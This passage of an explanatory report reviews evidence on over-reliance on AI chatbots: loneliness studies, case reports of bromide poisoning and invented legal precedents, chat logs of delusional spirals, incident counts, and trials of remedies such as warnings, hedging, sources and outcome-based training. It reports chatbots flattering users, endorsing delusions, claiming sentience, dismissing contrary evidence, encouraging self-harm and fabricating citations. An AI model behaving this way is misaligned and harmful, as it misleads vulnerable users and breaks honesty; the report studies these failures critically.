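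These figures show that distress and reliance occur together, but not which came first. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and that half of the lonely people but only a fifth of the others become heavy users. Then 100 of the 260 heavy users are lonely (38%), compared with 100 of the 740 light users (about 14%). Heavy users are almost three times as likely to be lonely, even though the chatbot has not made anyone lonelier.

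Some people are clearly in distress before they turn to AI. The crises in the Claude conversations included bereavement and medical emergencies, which a chatbot is unlikely to have caused. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults, which suggests that some turn to it because they lack other help. But uninsured adults also tend to be younger, and younger people use AI more.

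Heavy chatbot use could still make people lonelier. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot every evening may stop calling his friends, become lonelier and talk to it more. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a paper on a four-week experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, cites earlier research that found loneliness to be both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use. It also cites studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, at least in the short term.

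The experiment compared different ways of interacting with a chatbot and different conversation tasks. It measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. A random comparison can show whether one style of conversation leaves people lonelier than another. It cannot by itself show the effect of heavy use, because participants who choose to talk more may already differ from the rest. Measuring loneliness at the start helps, but participants' lives can also change during the four weeks. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and use the chatbot more, without either change causing the other.

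To isolate the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, for instance by asking a random half of a group of regular users to cut down for several months. In their UK trial, Luettgau and colleagues assigned the topic of a single conversation and found no lasting difference in well-being, but this provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot every night.

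In Pew's June survey, 39% of Americans said chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, 19% said the opposite, and about three in ten were not sure. These are opinions about other people's use and do not help settle whether chatbots cause harm or benefit.

### Judging news with AI help for four weeks

Mansoor's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* describes an MIT study from April 2026 that followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether pairs of news headlines and images were real. AI assistants were useful for detecting fake news, but participants who relied on them too much became worse at spotting misinformation themselves.

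Programmers in the trial by Shen and Tamkin similarly completed their task with AI but learned less from it. The MIT study covered a longer period and tested a task that almost everyone faces. The researchers attribute the decline partly to the assistants favouring accurate answers over teaching people how to judge. Anku Rani, who co-led the study, says people feel they are getting better at certain tasks when research shows they are not.

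With 67 participants, a few unusual people could strongly affect the result. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, as they are with loneliness. People who found the task hard may have relied on the AI more, and they might have done worse in later tests anyway. A participant's score may also fall without the AI because they have lost the habit of trying, which could return within days. Four weeks is too short to distinguish this from a lasting loss of skill.

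### Who does the counting

OpenAI and Anthropic hold the records, decide which conversations to study and publish results about their own products. Both studies had outside co-authors from institutions including Duke, Harvard and the University of Toronto, but the companies still have an interest in how the results look. Anthropic did publish unflattering findings, along with its classification instructions, which other companies could use to run the same analysis on their own chatbots.

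A subtler problem is that Claude graded conversations with Claude. If a model tells a woman what her brother secretly feels, a closely related model may not mark that as a fault when grading the reply. In February 2026, Anthropic began a pilot in which outside groups write their own questions about samples of conversations. The groups include a laboratory at the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Claude still reads the conversations and answers the questions.

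Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person from one week to the next. If the man with the pain under his ribs asks Claude about it, decides to wait and ends up in hospital ten days later, the record ends with his last message, in which he may well thank Claude. Gallup could count him as someone who skipped a visit, but only if he remembers that the chatbot influenced his decision and is well enough to answer the survey.

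## Case reports and incident records

A case report starts with the harm, unlike a usage record, and a doctor, judge or relative then works back to the conversation. One well-documented case is enough to show that harm can happen in a particular way. It can't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the people who read a similar answer and ignored it. It also can't show what the same person would have done without the chatbot.

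### A substitute for table salt

A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history went to an emergency department and said that his neighbour was poisoning him. His doctors published the case in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. An abridged version appears as *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI.

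The man was very thirsty but distrusted the water that the staff offered him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the doctors held him involuntarily. His blood seemed to contain too much chloride, but the usual laboratory test registers bromide as chloride. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was well known in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3.

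As he recovered, he said he had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was unhealthy and had been surprised to find advice only on eating less sodium. Having studied nutrition at college, he decided to experiment on himself by giving up chloride instead. He consulted ChatGPT, read that bromide can replace chloride, bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

The doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. The answer included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The doctors think the answer the man read was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. If so, he may have misread a correct answer. In that case, a question about what he wanted the substitute for might have protected him, but more accurate facts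 would not have.

The evidence that bromide made him ill is strong, because the doctors measured his bromide level and his psychosis faded over three weeks of treatment. He left hospital without antipsychotic medication and was still well two weeks later. The evidence that the chatbot was to blame is weaker. He had already decided to give up chloride, and he might have found bromide on a website. The doctors say a medical expert would be very unlikely to suggest it. OpenAI referred Live Science to its terms, under which its services are not meant for diagnosis or treatment (*Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*). But the man probably did not think of changing his salt as treatment.

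He could have checked the answer by looking up what sodium bromide does to people. Taking it was a poor test, because the symptoms came on gradually and their cause was not obvious. He noticed acne, tiredness and poor sleep, and by the time he was seriously ill he suspected his neighbour of poisoning him.

### Six precedents that did not exist

The man had no expert to consult, but experts can also accept a chatbot's answer because it looks right. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions, describes the best-known example, from New York in 2023. Two lawyers represented a client who had sued the airline Avianca over an injury, and Avianca had asked the court to dismiss the claim. The lawyers' research subscription gave them little access to federal cases, so they asked ChatGPT for precedents.

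Two lawyers in a case against an airline submitted a filing that cited, and quoted from, at least six decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named as the author of an invented opinion. He objected above all to their failure to correct the error after others had pointed it out.

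A reader can easily check whether a precedent is real by searching legal databases, but an invented one looks exactly like a real one. Charlotin told AFP that legal citations follow a fixed format, which a chatbot can easily imitate (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Legal training helps a reader recognise the format, but not tell whether the case exists, because no lawyer knows every past case. Asking the chatbot for the full text doesn't verify the case, because the chatbot can invent the text too.

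Lawyers have continued to file AI output without checking it. In May 2026, a judge in Louisiana found seven false or distorted quotations in a filing. A law clerk had caught invented quotations in the first draft, but the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and submitted the result without reading it. Courts have made similar errors. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order from a federal court in Mississippi that cited a non-existent precedent and included statements from fictitious people. A clerk had used AI to draft it. The judge called the errors clerical, but an appeals court gave the case to another judge.

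### Counting the false filings

Charlotin's database held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had grown to 1,455 by 17 May 2026. The company Vaquill reports on its blog that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October.

Part of this growth may come from better searching, because readers send in cases and Charlotin adds old ones as he finds them. Counts for a fixed period are a better guide. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives 526 American cases for all of 2025 and 574 for the first half of 2026, about twice the pace. Lawyers' use of AI has probably grown too, and nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, so the share of those filings with invented material could have fallen even though cases came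 about twice as fast.

People represented themselves in 60% of the American cases, according to a LawDistrict analysis cited by Legal Reader. Of 3,609 errors, 53% were invented citations, 26% misdescribed a real case and 20% were false quotations. Courts may well miss misdescribed cases more often than invented ones, since a clerk who looks up a misdescribed case will find that it exists and has to read it to discover the problem.

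The database includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, apart from a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Even so, courts are unusually good at catching such errors because the opposing lawyer has a reason to check every citation, whereas nobody has a similar reason to check what a chatbot tells a patient at home.

### Conversations that turn mystical

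A single search could have tested the specific claims about the salt substitute and the precedents. Other people have come to harm in conversations that lasted for months and contained little that anyone could test. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm or whose families had reported it. Many came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. The researchers read the logs and used a language model to label each message. All 19 people showed signs of delusional thinking.

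The language played different roles in different conversations. One user wrote stories about the cosmos, asked the chatbot to play a prophet, and had it help with mystical texts. Eventually the user came to see the chatbot as one of the beings in those texts. The chatbot had been writing fiction on request, and its style would not have shown when the user began to take the fiction as fact.

Another user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards. The chatbot wrote one that described a woman as "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". When the user pasted it into new conversations, the chatbot said that the message had caused "emergent behavior". A mystical description in a prompt usually produces more mystical language, so the user had good reason to expect the same voice each time. The chatbot presented this ordinary effect as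 a sign of consciousness.

A third user came to believe there was a way to see into the future, based on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of some physics. A physicist could have corrected the mistake. When the user decided to tell space agencies about the discovery, the chatbot responded with flattery.

In a fourth log, the user did look for outside evidence, and showed the chatbot articles and the views of people they knew, which cast doubt on whether it was sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". After that, the user could see a friend's disagreement as part of the suppression, so nothing the friend said would show them that the belief was wrong.

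The chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. Much of this praise would suit almost anyone, as in the Barnum effect, but a chatbot can tie it to whatever the user has just written. When a chatbot presented itself as sentient, over 50% more messages tended to follow. These claims may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have prompted the claims.

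The study has no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily without becoming deluded. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots flatter ordinary users too, so the flattery in these logs cannot by itself explain why these 19 people were harmed. Milder forms of the same beliefs also occur. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes online "spiral" communities that form around a sense of spiritual awakening through AI, and treats this as something short of illness.

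### Whether the illness came first

Some of these people would probably have fallen ill without a chatbot. Morrin and colleagues, who collected 185 reports of harm, note that 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If one in 10,000 of them developed psychosis for the first time in a year for unrelated reasons, that would be 90,000 people, many of whom might talk to ChatGPT about their delusions. Long nights with a chatbot can also be an early symptom, since people in a manic episode sleep little and are full of ideas.

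Delusions have also long involved technology. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 description of patients who believed that a machine was influencing them through invisible wires. On this view, the chatbot supplies the theme of an existing illness. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) is similarly sceptical of "AI psychosis" as a new diagnosis, though it accepts that long conversations may change a person's sense of what is real. The comparison with 1919 is also limited because, unlike the imagined machine, a chatbot can reply by telling the patient that he is right.

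For *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 185 reports that a support group had gathered through its website. Ninety-five came from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. The clinicians found delusions in 102 reports. The most common theme, found in 47 of these, was a belief that AI was conscious, and 17 involved technological mysticism. In 50 of the 102, the chatbot had reportedly confirmed the beliefs.

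An earlier psychiatric diagnosis appears in 32.4% of the reports. This figure is probably too low, because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about diagnoses. Among people who wrote about themselves, it was 54.7%, though only 8.4% had previously had a psychotic disorder, the kind of illness that usually causes delusions. The raters suspected a first episode of mental illness in 44.9% of all reports and a worsening of an earlier illness in 11.4%, but they often disagreed about which cases were first episodes (kappa = 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement). Doctors have also described individual first episodes, including a case of new-onset psychosis (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025).

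The chat logs provide some evidence that chatbots contribute to users' delusions, whether the delusions or the chatbot use came first. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted two statistical models to the conversations that Moore and colleagues had collected. A model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. These results suggest that the chatbots were doing more than repeating the users, but they do not show whether the users would have recovered sooner, or stayed well, without the chatbots.

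*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what a different chatbot would have done. It gave newer models 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of these users and compared the new replies with the originals. A language model judged 86.2% of the original replies to be delusional, for instance because they endorsed a delusion or claimed sentience, compared with 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies.

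That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers had picked stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, it scored 50.3%, although it had written most of the original replies. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is therefore a fairer measure of progress between the two models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%, so the original chatbot was not uniquely bad. The users' messages stayed fixed, so the test cannot show whether a more sober reply would have changed anyone's mind.

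### Deaths among the reported cases

One of the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied died by suicide while in conversation with a chatbot. Four of the reports that Morrin and colleagues collected also describe a suicide. All four were written by someone other than the person affected, and the researchers could not verify them.

Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Long conversations may make models less likely to discourage self-harm. In a test for *DelusionEval*, the share of replies that failed to do so rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the model also received 350 earlier messages.

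A log can show that a chatbot failed to help someone at a particular moment, but not that a better reply would have prevented the person's death. The death may have had several causes, some never mentioned in the conversation. Courts now face this question of causation too, because lawsuits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT contributed to suicides.

### What incident counts measure

Ibrahim and colleagues examined 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering 2015 to 2025 and all kinds of AI, to see how often reported harm involves over-reliance. Three language models used each incident's title and description to classify whether people had relied on the system without adequate checking. The study counted only the 147 incidents (11%) that all three models classified as over-reliance.

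The number of over-reliance incidents rose over the decade, but their share of all reported incidents stayed roughly steady. For example, if a database receives 100 reports one year and 300 a few years later, and 11% involve over-reliance each time, the count rises from 11 to 33. One would expect this pattern if people used AI more, or reported its failures more, without becoming more careless.

The count of 147 is uncertain. One of the researchers labelled 100 of the incidents by hand and agreed with the models on 78. Half of this sample should have been incidents that the models had labelled as over-reliance, but the paper gives the share as 37%, so the check cannot be used to correct the total.

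A larger problem is reporting bias, since some harms are much more likely to be reported than others. A harm is recorded only if somebody notices it, connects it with an AI system and makes it public. Suppose people notice half of all harms, trace a fifth of those to AI, and publish a tenth of the ones they trace. Then one harm in 100 reaches the database (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01). If news coverage doubles the share that people publish, the count doubles even though the number of harms has not changed.

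This bias may have affected the reports of delusions. Among those that gave a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that ChatGPT began to remember earlier chats in April, the same month OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. But chatbot use was also growing, and the support group's data begin in August 2025, when people would have remembered recent harm most clearly. The bias can also inflate a count, because a form that asks about harm linked to chatbots will attract people who blame the chatbot for an illness with another cause.

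Strange and serious cases are the most likely to become public. A case of bromide poisoning appears in a medical journal, but there is no record of the afternoon a technician wasted on a chatbot's wrong answer. If a man with pain under his ribs consults a chatbot and goes to hospital too late, his doctor may never ask about the chatbot. If a woman follows a chatbot's bad advice and her brother stops speaking to her, she will probably think of it as a family quarrel, and nobody will file a report.

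## Trials of ways to reduce over-reliance

People seldom report harm from bad answers, so developers cannot rely on complaints to learn whether a remedy works. They have to test it on users. A good test counts both the wrong answers and the right answers people accept, because a warning that made people reject everything would end over-reliance but also make the chatbot useless. Some trials count neither and instead ask people how much they trust AI, which only weakly predicts what they do.

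### Warnings

Many chatbots display a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" near the text box. The warning is meant to make users aware of the risk so that they check the answers.

In November 2023 the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, tested a warning about the risks of AI in an experiment with about 5,000 people. Participants looked up answers on a government website, such as whether a landlord could raise the rent by 35% three months into a one-year tenancy. Some had no chatbot, and the rest had one of four versions, only one of which included the warning. According to BIT's *AI chatbots in public services* (2023), 46% of people without a chatbot agreed that AI is trustworthy, compared with 59% of those who had a full-page chatbot, with or without the warning.

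The trial did not measure whether the warning made people more careful with wrong answers. Only about half of those with a full-page chatbot sent it a message, which left many of the others with no answer to check.

A longer warning can lower trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 people to see either the short disclaimer quoted in the title or a series of cards, each describing one risk of language models and giving an example of a flawed health conversation. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations with a chatbot. Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 among those who had read the cards and 3.13 among those who had seen the disclaimer. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Adding an explanation of how a language model works made no clear difference.

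On average, the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot (3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for the short disclaimer). People who knew more about AI felt more confident after reading the cards, while those who least enjoyed analytical thinking felt less confident. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but people preferred the chatbot for companionship whatever they had read.

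It is unclear whether this loss of trust is an improvement, because participants did not have to tell good answers from bad ones. They may have become more careful or just more negative. They could also have guessed which answer the researchers expected, since they read several cards about AI's failures before being asked about trust. Everyone in the comparison group saw the short disclaimer, so the experiment cannot show whether the disclaimer has any effect. The cards also take time to read, and people who had to read them before every conversation would probably soon click past them.

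### Wording that expresses doubt

A general warning applies equally to every answer, but a chatbot can instead express doubt about a particular one. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how the wording of such doubt affects users. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that "I'm not sure, but..." made people in this experiment rely less on wrong answers. An impersonal version, along the lines of "there is uncertainty, but...", was less effective. People may take the first-person wording as the adviser's own doubt about the answer and the impersonal one as a routine disclaimer.

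*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives rates of reliance for dozens of such phrases. People relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52%, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% and "I am certain it's" 96%. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance, but the difference between 4% and 96% is too large for that. A developer could therefore change how much people rely on a chatbot by editing a few words, without making its answers more accurate. Leaving out such phrases also affects reliance because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, people take a plain statement as a confident one.

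### Blanket and calibrated hedges

Hedging helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives the technician 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and she has time to check 30. If all 100 contain the word "may", she has to choose at random and will catch about 6 of the 20 errors. If the chatbot hedges only the 30 answers it is least confident in, and half of those are wrong, she can check those 30 and catch 15 errors. The other 70 answers contain 5 errors, so each one she accepts unchecked has about a 7% chance of being wrong.

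Hedging every answer also makes each one harder to refute, so a developer who rewards a model for sounding uncertain, without checking whether it is uncertain, will encourage vague answers.

Graders can discourage generic caveats by checking whether a model says what it is unsure about. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) scores how a model handles uncertainty from 1 to 5. A generic "please consult a doctor" earns only 2. Naming the source of the doubt earns 3, and confidence in proportion to the evidence earns 4. A 5 also requires separating what is established from what is only probable or possible and, where relevant, suggesting a step that would reduce the doubt.

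For the man with the pain under his ribs, "this could be many things, so see a doctor" would earn a 2. A reply would score much higher if it stated that gallstones are possible, that nobody can rule them out without a scan, and that pain after fatty meals would make them more likely. He could also act on that reply by noting when the pain comes. The rubric is only a proposal, and a high score does not show that patients make better decisions.

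Developers need to know how much confidence people read into each phrase before a model can choose a fitting one. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), researchers had language models write many versions of the same answer, from highly confident ones to refusals, and people annotated them.

### Showing where the model is unsure

Numbers and colours avoid the ambiguity of words, but they have not clearly helped users. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. A second saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument. A fourth saw words highlighted in red, with darker shades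 for more uncertain words.

None of the displays made people more accurate. The group without any display got 65.7% of the questions right, and the other three got between 61.7% and 64.8%. The highlighted words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and the increase was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones. When only a few words are red, people may conclude that they can trust the rest.

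The diagram made people check less. They clicked on links for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without a display, and searched the web less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. If so, people were relying on the model's assessment of its own answer.

That assessment may have been poor. The researchers adjusted the diagram's scores with an existing calibration method, but they did not select answers based on the quality of their scores, because they wanted to show how current methods perform. Even with such methods, scores are often too high when the answer is wrong. The red highlighting has another weakness. It is based on how likely the model was to choose each word, so it may mark a word as uncertain because the model could have written either "illness" or "disease", even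 when only the wording is uncertain and not the fact. The trial therefore shows that the uncertainty displays developers could easily build at the time did not help with these questions, though better calibrated scores might.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Explanations and sources seem to make an answer easier to check, but they also make it look more authoritative. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by giving 308 people eight factual questions with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

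| Theta's answer included | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

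Explanations made participants more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. The sources were links to real, relevant and generally accurate pages, so they often contradicted Theta when it was wrong. Sources that a chatbot has invented, or that repeat its mistake, could not help in this way.

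Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked still gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Sources also raised people's confidence in their final answers when Theta was wrong (from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale when it gave no explanation). Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

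Whether a chatbot should add an explanation to its sources depends partly on how often it is right. In this experiment, Theta was wrong half the time, and sources alone led to slightly more correct final answers than sources with an explanation (about 52.6% and 51.5%). If the rates in the table held for a more accurate chatbot, adding an explanation would lead to more correct final answers once the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time, because people accept more of the right answers when they see an explanation, although they also accept more of the wrong ones.

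People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations visibly contradicted themselves (69.7%, compared with 83.3% when the explanations were consistent). For example, one of Theta's explanations claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. The evidence is weaker than for sources because the contradictions arose by chance in only three of the 12 wrong explanations, and those three questions may have been easier. Still, a program that compared the statements in an answer and marked any conflict could help users. Removing the contradictions without correcting the answer would make the error harder to notice.

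Users can also try asking the chatbot to explain its answer or to say why it might be wrong. Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then answer them again after using follow-up prompts like these. In 44 of 47 cases, people kept their first answer. They became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in eight. Sixteen people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the follow-up prompts seem to have reassured people more often than they led them to correct an answer.

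### Making the user think first

People who form an opinion before seeing advice may be more likely to notice when the two conflict. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, before chatbots were common. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then replace it with one that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation, and for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

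The researchers compared two ordinary designs, which showed the advice at once, with three meant to make people think. In one, people decided alone, then saw the advice and could change their decision. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The three did not differ significantly, so the results apply to them as a group and cannot show that deciding first works best.

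When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with the new ones. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with the new designs. But people without AI picked the right one for 49% of the same meals, so the new designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. For the whole decision, including the replacement, the share who followed wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance.

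Thinking first may also have led people to reject some good advice. Across all the meals, they picked the right ingredient to remove 57% of the time with the new designs and 56% with the ordinary ones. Since they did much better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%. The researchers did not report this comparison, and such a small difference may be due to chance.

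People rated the new designs as more complex, though they did not find the task any harder. When the advice was wrong, they tended to do worse with the designs they liked and trusted more. Their dislike of the new designs is understandable, because the delay or extra step comes with every question, including the many for which the advice is good, and people rarely see the mistakes it prevents. The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort improved from 2% to 11% correct on the whole decision, while the others went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change.

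The same method would be easy to try with a chatbot. Before the woman asks whether to apologise, the chatbot could have her write down what she is inclined to do and why. She would then at least know if its reply changed her mind. But a chatbot can argue for its advice at length, so it may overcome a first opinion more easily than a list of ingredients did. To avoid burdening everyone, Liu and colleagues suggest intervening only when a user's behaviour, such as rapid copying, points to over-reliance.

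### Training on later regret

The remedies so far try to make users more careful without changing the model. Developers can also change what they reward in training. In ordinary RLHF, raters score an answer before anyone knows the result of relying on it, so the score depends on the result they expect, which the answer itself influences. If a chatbot tells a customer that a television has an 8K screen, the customer expects to be satisfied and gives a high rating, whether or not the screen is 8K.

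In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), whose group also devised the Bullshit Index, trained a chatbot using ratings given after the rater had seen the outcome of its advice. The chatbot advised a customer, the customer chose a product, and a simulator showed whether the product met the customer's requirement. The rater then scored the conversation. The simulated outcome did not depend on the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating did not help the chatbot score higher. In training, a larger language model played both the customer and the rater.

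The researchers then had 200 people shop with a small model, Llama-3-8b, that had received one kind of training or the other. They measured the value of each purchase as follows:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product ÷ the price paid

A customer who paid $1,000 for an 8K television when another 8K model cost $800 would score 0.8.

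| Measure | Trained on first impressions | Trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, customers rated the two chatbots almost equally. A company that looked only at end-of-conversation ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the better one.

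The training also seems to have had some effect outside the shop. On tests of hallucination, the model's average score was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on first impressions and 0.50 after training on outcomes. Sycophancy fell only slightly.

This is strong evidence for questions with a definite outcome that a program can simulate. A simulator can look up whether a television has an 8K screen, but it can only guess whether the woman's brother will answer her letter. If it assumes that apologies always work, the training will reward advice to apologise, even though it doesn't reward exaggeration. The method can also miss the harm of excessive caution. In the trial, people who bought nothing received no further information, so a customer whom the chatbot talked out of a good purchase would not have found out that this was a mistake.

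### Abstaining and retreating to a safer claim

Developers can train a model to abstain by finding questions it usually gets wrong and rewarding it for replying "I don't know" to those. A scoring rule that penalises errors, such as the one Kalai and colleagues propose, serves the same purpose. But the model will also withhold some right answers, as GPT-5 did when it had to abstain whenever two of its answers disagreed. This kind of training needs questions with known answers.

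A model that can't give a specific answer reliably can often give a less specific one that is more likely to be right, instead of saying "I don't know". A program can look for such an answer by having the model answer the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree at each level of detail. It then gives the most specific claim that reaches a target, such as a 90% chance of being right. Repetition alone does not show that a claim is true, so the developer first has to use questions with known answers to measure how often claims with a given level of agreement are right. The 90% is an average over similar questions and may not hold for a new kind of problem.

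Suppose the technician's server reports an error in one of its 30 configuration files but doesn't show which one. She asks a chatbot which file to check, and the program collects 20 answers. For simplicity, assume that the share of answers that agree equals the chance that they are right.

| Claim | Answers that agree | Chance of being right | Files left to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The error is in shop.conf." | 9 of 20 | 45% | 1 |
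| "The error is in the folder called sites." | 15 of 20 | 75% | 6 |
| "The error is in a configuration file." | 19 of 20 | 95% | 30 |

With a target of 70%, the program names the folder. At ten minutes per file, she can read all six files in an hour, with a 75% chance of finding the error. With a target of 90%, the program gives only "a configuration file". That claim is the most reliable of the three, but she already knew it.

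The retreat stops being useful when the answer no longer changes what the user would do. At that point the program should abstain and, if possible, suggest how to find out more, for instance by turning on detailed error messages. That point depends on what the user already knows, so the program cannot always identify it.

The method also discards information. The chatbot could instead say that the error is probably in the sites folder and that shop.conf is the most likely file, with a 45% chance. She would then open shop.conf first and check the other five if necessary. This is more useful to someone who understands the percentages, but the trial by Villavicencio and colleagues gives reason to doubt that most people would use them well.

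### Fewer wrong answers without losing right ones

Two of the trials measured agreement with right and wrong answers separately, and the results of Buçinca and colleagues allow a rough estimate. The table shows each remedy's effect in percentage points. For the three designs that make people think, the last column shows the estimated change in correct choices when the advice was right.

| Remedy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
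|---|---|---|
| One uncertainty score for the answer | +3 | −6 |
| A score for each step | 0 | −1 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | +6 | +6 |
| Explanation | +5 | +11 |
| Sources | −10 | +6 |
| Explanation and sources | −1 | +13 |
| Making people think first | −16 | about −5 |

Only providing sources clearly improved both outcomes, and that result depends on the links being accurate and users being willing to open them. The rows in the table come from different tasks, so the sizes of the changes are not strictly comparable, and several of the small changes may be due to chance. The table omits the warnings tested by BIT and by Zhou and colleagues because those studies measured attitudes. Training on outcomes greatly reduced bad purchases, but Liang and colleagues did not report separately how often customers rejected good advice.

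The last column becomes more important as chatbots improve. Suppose a chatbot is right 95 times in 100 and makes people think first, with the effects that Buçinca and colleagues found for the first choice. The share of people who decide correctly would rise by 19 percentage points on the five wrong answers, adding about one good decision, but fall by about 5 points on the 95 right answers, losing nearly five. The extra step would then be worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does at least five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true for a question about pain under the ribs, but probably not for most questions about a spreadsheet.

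## Company rules, laws and liability

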